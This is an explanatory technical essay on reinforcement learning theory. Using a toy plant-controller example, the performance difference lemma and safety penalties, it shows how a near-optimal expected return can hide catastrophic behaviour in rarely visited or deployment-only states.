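# Why a small expected-return gap permits arbitrary behavior in rarely visited states

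## What does a return gap measure?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to behave by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for them. The designer chooses the rewards, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. The agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation.

Reinforcement learning rarely produces the best possible policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as finding an approximately optimal policy by interacting with the environment, without a full specification of how that environment works. Researchers usually measure how close a policy is to optimal by its return gap, which is the reward the best policy would collect on average minus the reward the trained policy collects on average. A policy with a small return gap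 counts as near-optimal.

The return gap is a single number that averages over behavior in what may be an enormous range of situations. How much it reflects behavior in any one situation depends on that situation's weight in the average.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, the environment is in some *state* $s_t$, a description of the situation that includes everything relevant to what happens next. The agent picks an *action* $a_t$ and receives a *reward* $r(s_t, a_t)$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s_t, a_t)$, which depends only on the current state and action. Each run starts in state $s$ with probability $\rho(s)$.

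A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking each action $a$ in each state $s$. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. Because a policy covers every state, it also specifies what the agent would do in states it has never visited.

A hypothetical industrial plant has three states: *running*, *warning* and *ruined*. It always starts in *running*, where it gives a reward of 1 per step and the controller has no decision to make. After each running step, the plant moves to *warning* with probability 0.00001. An alarm then sounds, and the controller can close the valve or ignore the alarm. Closing the valve gives a reward of 0 and returns the plant to *running* at the next step. Ignoring the alarm also gives 0, but the plant then moves to *ruined* and stays there, with a reward of 0 at every step. On average, the plant runs for 100,000 steps before an alarm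 sounds.

Rewards arrive over time, and the theory usually counts later ones for less. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less, and the discounted sum of rewards is the *return*:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

The plant has $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as a reward now, and one 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. For the plant this is 100, the highest return any policy can achieve.

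*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) interprets discounting as a probability of $1-\gamma$, at each step, that the agent permanently enters a "death" state with no reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a run of the plant has a 1% chance of ending at each step and lasts 100 steps on average. Only about one run in a thousand includes a warning.

### Values, and the best the plant can do

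The *value* of a state under a policy is the return to expect when the agent starts there and follows that policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid s_0 = s\,\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the chance events, both in the environment and in the policy. Averaging once more, over the start states, gives the policy's *expected return*:

$$V^\pi(\rho) = \sum_s \rho(s)\, V^\pi(s)$$

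This is the figure that training tries to raise, and the one that people usually report afterwards. The value of an action in a state, written $Q$, is the return to expect when the agent takes that action first and follows the policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

An asterisk marks the best achievable values, so $V^*(s)$ is the largest value that any policy attains from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, prove the classical result that a single deterministic policy attains the maximum in every state at once. In the plant, a controller that fails in the warning state therefore gains nothing in the running state by doing so.

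The same textbook gives the Bellman optimality equations, which determine the optimal values. The optimal value of a state equals the $Q^*$ of its best action, and each $Q^*$ equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average optimal value of the next state. For the plant, solving these equations takes a few lines of arithmetic.

Ruined pays nothing forever, so $V^*(\text{ruined}) = 0$. In warning, ignoring the alarm pays 0 and leads to ruined, so its value is 0. Closing the valve pays 0 and leads to running one step later, so its value is $0.99 \times V^*(\text{running})$. Closing is better, and that makes $V^*(\text{warning}) = 0.99 \times V^*(\text{running})$. For running the equation reads

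$$V^*(\text{running}) = 1 + 0.99\left[0.99999\, V^*(\text{running}) + 0.00001\, V^*(\text{warning})\right]$$

Substituting the value of warning and solving gives

$$V^*(\text{running}) = \frac{1}{0.010000099} \approx 99.999, \qquad V^*(\text{warning}) \approx 98.999$$

Under an optimal controller, the expected return is about 100 from the running state and about 99 from the warning state. The controller loses only one step of production per alarm, and alarms are so rare that together they lower the expected return from running by a thousandth of a point.

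The *action loss* is the price of a single wrong move, on the assumption that everything afterwards goes as well as it can:

$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

The action loss is zero for a best action and positive for any other. Much of the literature uses the negative of this quantity and calls it the advantage of the optimal policy. Ignoring the alarm has an action loss of about 99, nearly everything the plant could ever earn, because no later action can undo it.

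### Where a policy spends its time

An error in a state matters to the return only to the extent that the agent gets there. The *visitation distribution* keeps track of that:

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s)$$

The probabilities are taken over runs that start in a state drawn from $\rho$ and follow $\pi$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes $d^\pi(s)$ sum to 1 over all states, so $d^\pi(s)$ is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in $s$. If each run ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, $d^\pi(s)$ is also the probability that a run's last state is $s$. How rare a state is therefore depends on the policy, the start states and the environment.

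Under the optimal policy, the plant spends about 0.0000099 of its discounted time in the warning state, or about one part in 100,000, and nearly all the rest in the running state. The table lists these shares by action, alongside the values.

| State and action | Optimal value of the action ($Q^*$) | Action loss | Share of discounted time under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running (no choice) | 99.999 | 0 | 0.9999901 |
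| Warning, close the valve | 98.999 | 0 | 0.0000099 |
| Warning, ignore the alarm | 0 | 98.999 | 0 |
| Ruined (no choice) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Three ways to fall short

The *state gap* compares the trained policy with the best one from a particular state:

$$V^*(s) - V^\pi(s)$$

The state gap counts every mistake the policy goes on to make, while the action loss counts only one. For example, the running state offers no choice of action, so its action loss is zero, but its state gap is positive whenever the controller mishandles later warnings.

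The *return gap* $\varepsilon$ is the average of the state gaps over the start states:

$$\varepsilon = V^*(\rho) - V^\pi(\rho) = \sum_s \rho(s)\left[V^*(s) - V^\pi(s)\right]$$

Since the plant always starts in running, its return gap equals the state gap of running. The state gap of warning has zero weight in that sum, so it affects $\varepsilon$ only through the small chance that the plant reaches warning before discounting has shrunk the consequences.

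A stricter measure takes the largest state gap and does no averaging at all. This is the *sup norm* (short for supremum norm) of the difference between the two value functions:

$$\lVert V^* - V^\pi \rVert_\infty = \max_s \left[V^*(s) - V^\pi(s)\right]$$

A controller that ignores the alarm has a state gap of about 99 in the warning state, and this gap would stay near 99 if alarms were a thousand times rarer.

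A sup norm below $\varepsilon$ guarantees a return gap below $\varepsilon$, since an average cannot exceed the largest value averaged, but the reverse does not hold. The two are easy to confuse because the literature uses the same letter and almost the same words for both. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) calls a policy $\varepsilon$-accurate only if it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value in every state. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) requires a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$ from one fixed start state when it compares how fast several algorithms reach an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy. A controller that fails in warning could satisfy the second definition and badly violate the first.

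### Why training leaves a gap

Training does not end with a return gap of exactly zero and every state visited, and more care would remove only some of the reasons why. If both conditions held, a policy would have little room to behave arbitrarily in rarely visited states.

One is finite data. The agent does not know the transition probabilities and has to infer them, directly or indirectly, from the transitions it has seen. Chi and colleagues report how much data this can take in a favorable setting, where the learner may query a simulator about any action in any state. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, there are processes for which no algorithm can reliably come within $\varepsilon$ in every state without a number of samples on the order of

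$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2}$$

leaving logarithmic factors aside. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ alone is a million, and halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the bill. This is a worst case, and easier processes may need far less. But an agent without a simulator is worse off in another respect, because it sees only the states that it happens to reach. A controller that learns from 10,000 steps of the running plant will, about nine times in ten, never have seen a warning at all.

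Approximation is another source. In a small problem, the learner can use a table with one entry for every state. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes* estimates that solving the game's Bellman equation exactly would have taken thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time. Larger problems therefore require a function with far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states, nowadays usually a neural network. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), deep reinforcement learning is still guided by the Bellman equation but replaces the exact table with function approximation, random samples and "bootstrapped" targets (training targets built partly from the learner's own current estimates). The approximating function may be unable to fit all states well, in which case fitting one region well makes the fit worse in another.

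And training stops at some point. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues give a bound in which all these sources appear side by side. It concerns the natural policy gradient, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the parameters of a policy so as to raise its expected return. After $T$ iterations the shortfall from the start state is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{T}} + \left(\frac{D_\infty\,\epsilon_{\text{approx}} + \kappa\,\epsilon_{\text{stat}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{1/2}$$

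$\epsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the error due to finite samples, and it falls toward zero as data accumulate. $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the error that remains even with the best fit in the chosen class of functions, and no amount of data removes it. The multipliers $\kappa$ and $D_\infty$ reflect how well the training data cover the states that an optimal policy visits. The fraction containing $T$ is the error from incomplete optimization. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it equals $100/\sqrt{T}$, so reducing it to 0.1 takes about a million iterations. These are upper bounds, and a real training run may do much better, but the formula's total stays above zero for any finite amount of data and number of iterations.

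*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter, points out that many states are so improbable that poor actions in them hardly affect the reward. It treats this as an opportunity, because a learner can put its effort into the states it meets often. Its example is TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which played with exceptional skill. The chapter suggests that the program may still choose badly in a large fraction of all possible positions, including ones that never come up in games against experts.

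This trade-off is sensible in backgammon, because a terrible move on a board that no opponent ever produces loses no games. The plant also has a rarely visited state, but it is the only state where the controller decides anything, and one wrong action there destroys all future production. Suppose that engineers train a controller for the plant and measure an expected return within 0.1% of the best, a shortfall of at most 0.1 on a scale of 100. That is excellent by the usual standard, but a controller that ignores every alarm also collects close to 100 from running. What can the engineers conclude from their measurement about what the controller does in the warning state?

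## How much misbehavior fits inside a small return gap?

The engineers can conclude nothing about the warning state. Take the worst controller that this plant could have, one that ignores every alarm. Its value is 0 in warning and in ruined, which leaves one equation, for the running state:

$$V^\pi(\text{running}) = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.99999\, V^\pi(\text{running})$$

The solution is $1/0.0100099 \approx 99.901$, compared with 99.999 for the optimal controller. The return gap is about 0.098, just within the engineers' tolerance of 0.1. The controller makes decisions only in the warning state, and this one gets every decision wrong. No controller for this plant can have a larger gap, so every possible controller passes the engineers' test.

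The same controller is within 0.1% of the best expected return, but its state gap in the warning state is 99. The chance that the plant gets through 100,000 running steps without an alarm is $0.99999^{100{,}000}$, or about 37%. In the other 63% of cases, an alarm sounds, the controller ignores it, and the plant is ruined.

The plant example uses convenient numbers, and the result may depend on them. A formula that splits the return gap into the contributions of individual mistakes shows how far the result generalizes.

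### Splitting the gap into single mistakes

Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the result now called the performance difference lemma in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Agarwal and colleagues remark in their textbook that several earlier analyses had already relied on it implicitly. The lemma compares any two policies, which here are the learned policy and an optimal one. The proof takes only a few lines.

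Write $\ell(s,a)$ for the action loss, $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$. By the Bellman equation for $Q^*$, the reward at step $t$ satisfies

$$r_t = V^*(s_t) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\right] - \ell(s_t,a_t)$$

Now let the learned policy $\pi$ run from a start state $s_0$. Multiply the equation for step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, add up all the steps, and average over runs. The rewards on the left add up to $V^\pi(s_0)$. On the right, the optimal values form the sum

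$$V^*(s_0) - \gamma V^*(s_1) + \gamma V^*(s_1) - \gamma^2 V^*(s_2) + \gamma^2 V^*(s_2) - \cdots$$

in which everything cancels except $V^*(s_0)$. (After $T$ steps a remainder $\gamma^T V^*(s_T)$ is still there, but it shrinks to zero because values stay within fixed limits.) What remains is $V^\pi(s_0) = V^*(s_0)$ minus the discounted action losses. Averaging over start states gives

$$\varepsilon = V^*(\rho) - V^\pi(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \ell(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

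The return gap is the expected discounted sum of the action losses that the learned policy runs up. To see where they come from, group them by state. Let $n^\pi(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$ be the expected discounted number of visits to $s$, which equals $d^\pi(s)/(1-\gamma)$. Then

$$\varepsilon = \sum_s n^\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \ell(s,a)$$

The return gap is exactly the sum, over all states, of the learner's expected discounted visits to a state times its expected action loss there. No term is negative, because no action beats the optimal one, so good behavior in one state cannot cancel bad behavior in another. But a state can contribute little either because the policy acts well there or because it rarely visits, and the gap can be the same in both cases.

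In the plant example, the controller that ignores alarms earns 1 per running step, so its discounted number of visits to the running state equals its return, 99.901. Each visit leads to an alarm one step later with probability 0.00001, so the discounted number of visits to the warning state is $0.99 \times 0.00001 \times 99.901 \approx 0.000989$. Multiplying this by the action loss of 98.999 gives 0.0979, the gap found above.

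In the original paper, Kakade and Langford multiply all values by $1-\gamma$, so the plant's gap of 0.098 is 0.00098 in their units.

### The learned policy's own visits

This formula counts the learned policy's visits, not the optimal policy's. Suppose the plant offered a second action in the running state, continuous maintenance, which lowers the reward from 1 to 0.9995 and prevents all alarms. A controller that always chooses maintenance collects 99.95, so its return gap is 0.049. The whole gap comes from its 100 discounted visits to the running state, each of which loses 0.00049. Because the controller never visits the warning state, the gap is the same whether it would close the valve in an alarm or ignore the alarm. The optimal controller skips maintenance and does get alarms, but the formula doesn't count its visits.

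The lemma also holds with the two policies exchanged. The weights are then the optimal policy's visits, and the quantity in each state is what the learner would gain by taking one optimal action and going back to its old ways afterwards:

$$\varepsilon = \sum_s n^{\pi^*}(s) \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s) \left[Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)\right]$$

In their paper on policy gradients, Agarwal and colleagues use this form to show when a policy that can't be improved by small changes is close to optimal. Their proof requires the learner to visit the states that an optimal policy visits.

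Both forms give the same total, but terms in the second can be negative. For the controller that always maintains and would also ignore an alarm, the warning state contributes about +0.098 and the running state about −0.049, which again sum to 0.049. The running state's term is negative because skipping maintenance for one step is a bad idea for a controller that cannot handle alarms. With the optimal policy's visits as weights, the flaw in the warning state shows up in the breakdown but not in the total, which is what people measure.

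Kakade and Langford call the difference between the two sets of weights a measure mismatch. A small change to a policy alters its return in proportion to the gains in the states it currently visits, but the policy's distance from the optimum depends on gains in the states an optimal policy visits. They describe the expected return as "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states", even where such improvement is necessary for near-optimal performance. This makes training by gradients difficult. The plant shows a separate problem that would remain even if training worked perfectly. Improvement at unlikely states may be unnecessary for near-optimal performance and still determine whether the plant survives.

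### Policies that differ only in rare states

Let $B$ be any set of states, and take two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that choose alike everywhere outside $B$. Start both in the same state and give them the same luck. Until a run first enters $B$, they take the same actions and collect the same rewards. They also enter $B$ at the same step $\tau$ and in the same state $s_\tau$. Only from then on can they differ, so

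$$V^\pi(\rho) - V^{\pi'}(\rho) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^\tau \left(V^\pi(s_\tau) - V^{\pi'}(s_\tau)\right)\right]$$

where runs that never enter $B$ count as zero. Let $R$ be the range of values, the highest value that any policy attains in any state minus the lowest. The difference in the inner brackets is at most $R$ in size. Therefore

$$\left|V^\pi(\rho) - V^{\pi'}(\rho)\right| \le \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^\tau\right] \times R$$

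The factor $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]$ is the discounted probability of entering $B$. If a run ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, this factor is the probability that the run reaches $B$ before it ends. The factor is the same for both policies because only behavior outside $B$ affects it. Runs that leave $B$ and return need no extra term, since the value at first entry already includes everything that follows.

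Let $\pi'$ be an optimal policy, and let $\pi$ copy it outside $B$ and do anything inside. The return gap of $\pi$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau] \times R$. If this product is no larger than $\varepsilon$, requiring a return gap of at most $\varepsilon$ places no constraint on behavior in $B$. The policy may act perfectly there, act at random, or pick the worst action every time. A real learner also makes some mistakes outside $B$. If those account for a gap of $\varepsilon_0$, behavior in $B$ is still unconstrained as long as $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau] \times R$ is at most $\varepsilon - \varepsilon_0$.

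For the plant, $B$ contains only the warning state. The discounted probability of entering it is 0.000989 and the range of values is 100, so the bound is 0.0989. The true difference between the best and the worst controller is 0.0979, so the bound, though crude, is only 1% too high here.

The bound does not depend on the number of states in $B$, so $B$ can contain nearly all states, as in backgammon, as long as the policy rarely enters any of them. Safety depends on which states are in $B$, and emergencies are obvious candidates because engineers work hard to make them rare. If the plant were made safer, so that alarms were ten times rarer, the return gap of the controller that ignores them would fall from 0.098 to about 0.0098. The controller's flaw would then be harder to detect, although its response to an alarm would be just as bad.

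Examining the test records more closely does not help either, because two policies that agree outside $B$ produce identical records until a run enters $B$. About nine in ten tests of 100 runs each include no alarm, and in those tests the best and worst controllers produce the same log.

### Late states

The argument also applies when every run enters $B$, as long as entry is late, because $\gamma^\tau$ is then small. If no run enters $B$ before step $t$, the discounted probability of entry is at most $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 1% of the value range permits any behavior in $B$ once $0.99^t \le 0.01$, which holds for $t \ge 459$. If the plant takes one step per second, that is less than eight minutes after the start.

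Suppose a tank in the plant overflows at step 459 of every run unless the controller opens a drain. A controller that never opens the drain destroys the plant in every run, but its expected return can still be within 1% of optimal.

A stricter tolerance pushes this limit out only slowly. Each tenfold reduction adds 229 steps. A discount factor closer to 1 has far more effect, and it also changes the verdict on the original plant with its rare alarms:

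| Discount factor $\gamma$ | First step at which behavior is free (tolerance of 1% of the value range) | Return gap from ignoring every alarm, as a share of the best return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 459 | 0.098% |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 0.99% |
| 0.9999 | 46,050 | 9.1% |
| 0.99999 | 460,515 | 50% |

Without discounting, the average reward per step over an endless run is about 0.99999 for the optimal controller and 0 for the one that ignores alarms. That gap is as large as it can be, even though the two controllers' discounted returns differ by only a tenth of a percent. Much of what the plant example shows is therefore an effect of discounting, and one could fairly object that nobody should train a plant controller with $\gamma = 0.99$ if the plant has to last for years.

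However, raising $\gamma$ also raises the worst-case number of samples that Chi and colleagues report, which grows with the cube of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Moving from 0.99 to 0.99999 multiplies it by a billion if $\varepsilon$ stays the same, and by a thousand if $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to the value range. A longer horizon also doesn't remove the difficulty with rare states. At $\gamma = 0.99999$, if an alarm comes once in ten million steps, the gap from ignoring it is back down to about 1%.

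### What a small gap does rule out

The lemma also yields a guarantee. Choose a threshold $\Delta$ and count only the actions that lose at least $\Delta$, with an action at step $t$ counting as $\gamma^t$. Each such action adds at least $\Delta$, suitably discounted, to a sum whose expected total is $\varepsilon$. This is Markov's inequality, and it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{\ell(s_t,a_t) \ge \Delta\}\right] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta}$$

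where the symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The expected discounted number of actions that lose at least $\Delta$ is at most $\varepsilon/\Delta$. A near-optimal policy cannot make expensive mistakes often, at least not early on.

With a gap of 0.1 and a loss of 98.999, the plant's controller can ignore at most 0.00101 alarms per run in this discounted sense. A controller that ignores every alarm ignores 0.00099, so the bound is correct and almost tight but does not restrict the controller at all. The bound limits the frequency of alarms multiplied by the share that the controller ignores, and alarms are rare enough to keep this product below the limit even when that share is 100%. To be sure that a controller ignores no more than 1% of its alarms, the engineers would need a return gap of at most about 0.00098, or one thousandth of a percent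 of the return.

If the controller is deterministic, the engineers can use a much looser tolerance. Such a controller either always closes the valve or always ignores the alarm, so any gap below 0.0979 proves that it closes the valve. A tolerance of 0.09 would therefore have ruled out a controller that ignores the alarm, which the tolerance of 0.1 did not. But the engineers can find this cutoff only if they know how often alarms occur and how much return the controller loses by ignoring one. By then they have identified the warning state as the dangerous one, which they could not have done from the return gap alone, and they could test the controller there directly.

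Because the count is discounted, it limits later actions less. Over the first $T$ steps, the bound on the ordinary, undiscounted number of such actions is $\varepsilon/(\Delta\gamma^T)$. This is 100 times $\varepsilon/\Delta$ by step 459 and more than $10^{436}$ times $\varepsilon/\Delta$ after 100,000 steps. That is why a controller with a gap below 0.1 can have a 63% chance of ruining the plant.

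The guarantee does not limit how often a policy takes actions with small enough losses. A run contains $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ discounted actions, so a policy with a return gap of 0.1 could lose 0.001 on every one. Whether such losses are harmless depends on what the reward measures. Ignoring the alarm has a large action loss because the reward includes lost production. If the ruined plant also poisoned a river and the reward did not include that harm, the action loss would be no larger. An action that did harm without affecting the reward would have zero loss, so even a policy with a perfect return could take it.

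### Making catastrophe expensive

The designer can increase $\Delta$ by attaching a penalty $C$ to the catastrophe, large enough that even a tiny probability of it noticeably lowers the expected return.

Let $J^\pi$ be the return of a policy from the task alone, and let $p^\pi$ be its discounted probability of catastrophe. The penalized return is $J^\pi - C p^\pi$. Compare the learned policy $\pi$ with the safest policy $\sigma$, the one with the smallest probability of catastrophe. If $\pi$ has a return gap of at most $\varepsilon$, it cannot fall short of $\sigma$ by more than $\varepsilon$ either:

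$$J^\pi - C p^\pi \ge J^\sigma - C p^\sigma - \varepsilon$$

Rearranging gives

$$p^\pi - p^\sigma \le \frac{\varepsilon + (J^\pi - J^\sigma)}{C}$$

In the plant, the safest controller is also the most productive, so the term in parentheses is never positive and the excess probability of catastrophe is at most $\varepsilon/C$. If safety reduces task return, the bound rises to $(\varepsilon + W)/C$, where $W$ is the most task return any policy can gain by being less safe. Since $W$ does not depend on the penalty, a large enough $C$ makes this bound small too.

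Suppose the plant's designers set the penalty to $C = 10{,}000$ and apply it at the moment the controller ignores an alarm. The return gap of a controller that ignores every alarm then rises from 0.098 to about 9.99, far above a tolerance of 0.1. A controller that meets this tolerance can ignore at most about 1% of alarms. The penalty therefore works, provided that training still gets within 0.1 of the optimum.

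That proviso matters because the penalty widens the range of values, which now runs from −10,000 to 100. The engineers originally accepted a shortfall of 0.1% on a scale of 100. If they accept 0.1% on the new scale, their tolerance is 10.1, and the controller that ignores every alarm passes again. A bigger penalty would not change this. The controller's gap is the discounted probability of an alarm times the loss from ignoring it, and that loss grows no faster than the value range, so the gap never exceeds 0.0989% of the range for any $C$. The first-entry argument gives the same result in general. Behavior in $B$ can be arbitrary whenever $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau] \le \varepsilon/R$, and the penalty affects this condition only through $R$.

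So the penalty helps to the extent that $\varepsilon$ does not grow with it. One reason to expect $\varepsilon$ to grow is that the worst-case number of samples given by Chi and colleagues is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ for rewards between 0 and 1. Fitting the penalized plant's rewards into that interval requires shifting them and dividing by 10,001, which shrinks an error of 0.1 by the same factor. Holding the error at 0.1 in the original units then takes about a hundred million times as many samples in the worst case.

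For the plant, that figure is far too pessimistic. Ignoring an alarm always has the same consequence, so a learner with a simulator could discover it in a single query. But the controller has no simulator in ordinary training, and the penalty does not make alarms more frequent. If the controller has never encountered an alarm, it has never incurred the penalty, so the size of $C$ has not affected what it learned.

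*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), short for reward-only safe reinforcement learning, defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty on unsafe states that makes optimal policies safe, whatever the task rewards are. A policy counts as safe if it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state. The paper proves a lower and an upper bound on this penalty in terms of the environment's diameter, which is roughly how long a run can take to reach an end state, and its controllability, which is roughly how much the choice of policy changes the probability of ending safely.

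An optimal policy has $\varepsilon = 0$, so by the inequality above, its excess probability of catastrophe is at most $W/C$. Suppose every policy except the safest ones exceeds the minimum probability of catastrophe by at least $\delta > 0$. Then only the safest policies can be optimal when the penalty $C$ is above $W/\delta$. A long diameter allows $W$ to be large, because the agent can collect more reward along the way, and poor controllability makes $\delta$ small, so both require a bigger penalty.

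Nangue Tasse and colleagues also prove that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. In practice, they estimate a sufficient penalty from the agent's learned value function. They warn against choosing an enormous penalty because it can slow learning. For a given amount of training, then, $\varepsilon$ may not stay fixed as the penalty grows.

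Their theorem on penalty size concerns optimal policies. Under the plant's own rewards, the optimal controller closes the valve without any penalty, so a penalty of zero is enough to make the optimal policy safe. But at that penalty, a controller that ignores every alarm has a return gap of 0.098. A penalty that makes the optimal policy safe can therefore leave a near-optimal policy unsafe, and the bound $(\varepsilon + W)/C$ still applies to near-optimal policies.

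Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) later replaced the estimate with a simpler rule in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*. The agent tracks its lowest and highest estimated state values and uses the difference as the penalty for unsafe transitions. They report that agents learn safe policies this way in high-dimensional continuous control tasks, which is evidence that a moderate penalty can work well where the agent has a chance to run into the hazards during training.

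The same rule is less reassuring in the plant. If the agent's estimates matched the unpenalized values, which lie between 0 and 100, the penalty would be 100. Ignoring every alarm would then produce a gap of about 0.197, double the gap without the penalty, and a controller within 0.1 of the optimum could still ignore half of the alarms. An agent that had never encountered an alarm would have no unsafe transition to penalize.

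Designers can also take the catastrophe out of the reward and limit it separately. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximizes its return subject to a budget on the expected total cost of unsafe events. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give 25 as an example of a threshold in earlier work and argue that thresholds of that size fail to minimize the probability of unsafe outcomes. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues object in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a budget on expected cost still permits rare catastrophic failures in individual runs. In the plant example, even a budget of 0.001 permits such failures. If ignoring an alarm has a cost of 1, discounted in the same way as reward, the controller that ignores every alarm has an expected cost of 0.000989, which is within the budget.

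Oh and colleagues require the probability of catastrophe to be exactly zero, which they note is the limiting case of a constrained process with a zero budget or infinite costs. With a finite penalty and a positive return gap, designers can make the bound $\varepsilon/C$ small, but not zero.

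## What does the bound say about states that training never reaches?

So far, we have assumed that the plant is the same in deployment as in training and always starts in *running*. Deployment rarely matches training that closely. A real plant may restart after a power cut with the alarm already sounding, or develop faults that its simulator lacks.

Suppose that only the start states change, while the rewards and the dynamics stay the same. The optimal values and the action losses then stay the same too, because they do not depend on where a run begins. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability that a deployment run starts in state $s$, and let $\ell^\pi(s)$ be the learned policy's expected action loss in $s$. Write $n^\pi_\rho(s)$ and $n^\pi_\mu(s)$ for its expected discounted visits to $s$ in training and in deployment. The performance difference lemma applies to both:

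$$\varepsilon = \sum_s n^\pi_\rho(s)\,\ell^\pi(s), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{dep}} = \sum_s n^\pi_\mu(s)\,\ell^\pi(s)$$

Only the visits differ. Since no action loss is negative, each term of the deployment sum is at most the largest ratio of visits times the matching term of the training sum. Adding up the terms gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{dep}} \le \left(\max_s \frac{n^\pi_\mu(s)}{n^\pi_\rho(s)}\right) \varepsilon$$

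The deployment gap is at most the return gap times the largest ratio of deployment visits to training visits. (Visitation distributions give the same ratio, because the factor $1-\gamma$ cancels.)

If the deployed plant starts in *warning*, the controller that ignores every alarm visits that state exactly once before it ruins the plant. In training it makes 0.000989 discounted visits there, so the ratio is $1/0.000989$, or about 1,011. The gap rises from 0.098 to 99, and the bound is exact.

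If every deployment run starts in the same state, the largest ratio is one divided by the discounted probability that a training run reaches that state, because a training run that gets there continues just like a deployment run that starts there. If instead 1% of deployment runs start with an alarm and the rest start in *running*, the largest ratio is about 11 and the gap is about 1.09.

The bound requires the dynamics to stay the same because the action losses depend on them. Suppose the deployed plant is old and sounds alarms a hundred times as often. The controller that ignores them then has a gap of 8.9, close to the value calculated from the ratio of visits to the warning state, because more frequent alarms hardly change the loss from ignoring one. But if an installer fitted the valve backwards, so that closing it ruined the plant and leaving it alone did no harm, even a controller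 with a return gap of zero in training would make the wrong choice at every alarm.

### States with no weight in training

The ratio has training visits in the denominator, so it grows without limit as a state becomes rarer and is infinite for a state that the policy never visits during training. The bound then does not limit the deployment gap, even if $\varepsilon$ is zero.

A direct argument gives the same result without dividing by zero. If we change an optimal policy's actions in a state that no training run enters, every training run goes exactly as before, so the policy still has a return gap of zero. More training data of the same kind would not reveal the change, and neither would a tighter tolerance, a higher discount factor or a larger penalty for catastrophe. The theorem that one policy can be optimal in every state does not rule out such a change, because other policies with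 the same return may be optimal only in the states they visit.

The remedy depends on why the state has little or no weight. In the original plant, alarms are rare in training, so the ratio is large but finite. Engineers can lower it by starting some training runs with the alarm sounding. If they do so in 1% of runs, the controller that ignores alarms has a return gap of 1.09 and fails the test it passed before.

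Other states exist in the training environment, but the learned policy never reaches them. For example, the controller that always chooses continuous maintenance never reaches the *warning* state. If maintenance cost nothing, that controller would be optimal, with a return gap of exactly zero. A different policy would reach *warning*, and so would this one if a disturbance interrupted maintenance. The learner may even have visited the state earlier in training, when its policy was different, but we can't tell that from the final policy's return gap. Here too, engineers can put the plant into *warning* and see what happens.

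If the simulator has no alarms, every controller collects 100 in it, so every controller has a return gap of zero, including one that will ignore the first real alarm. The warning state is then a deployment-only state, meaning that it has zero probability in training but can occur in use. No amount of exploration inside the simulator will reach it. Unless someone adds alarms to the simulator, the controller's response to the warning state will depend entirely on how it generalizes from other states.

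A limit on the harm from unvisited states has to depend on how likely the policy is to enter them in deployment. If the policy acts optimally everywhere else, then by the first-entry argument its expected-return gap in the deployed plant is at most the discounted probability of entering those states times the range of values. This bound is about 0.099 if alarms are as rare in the real plant as before, and 100 if the plant always starts with an alarm.

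### Average errors and concentrability

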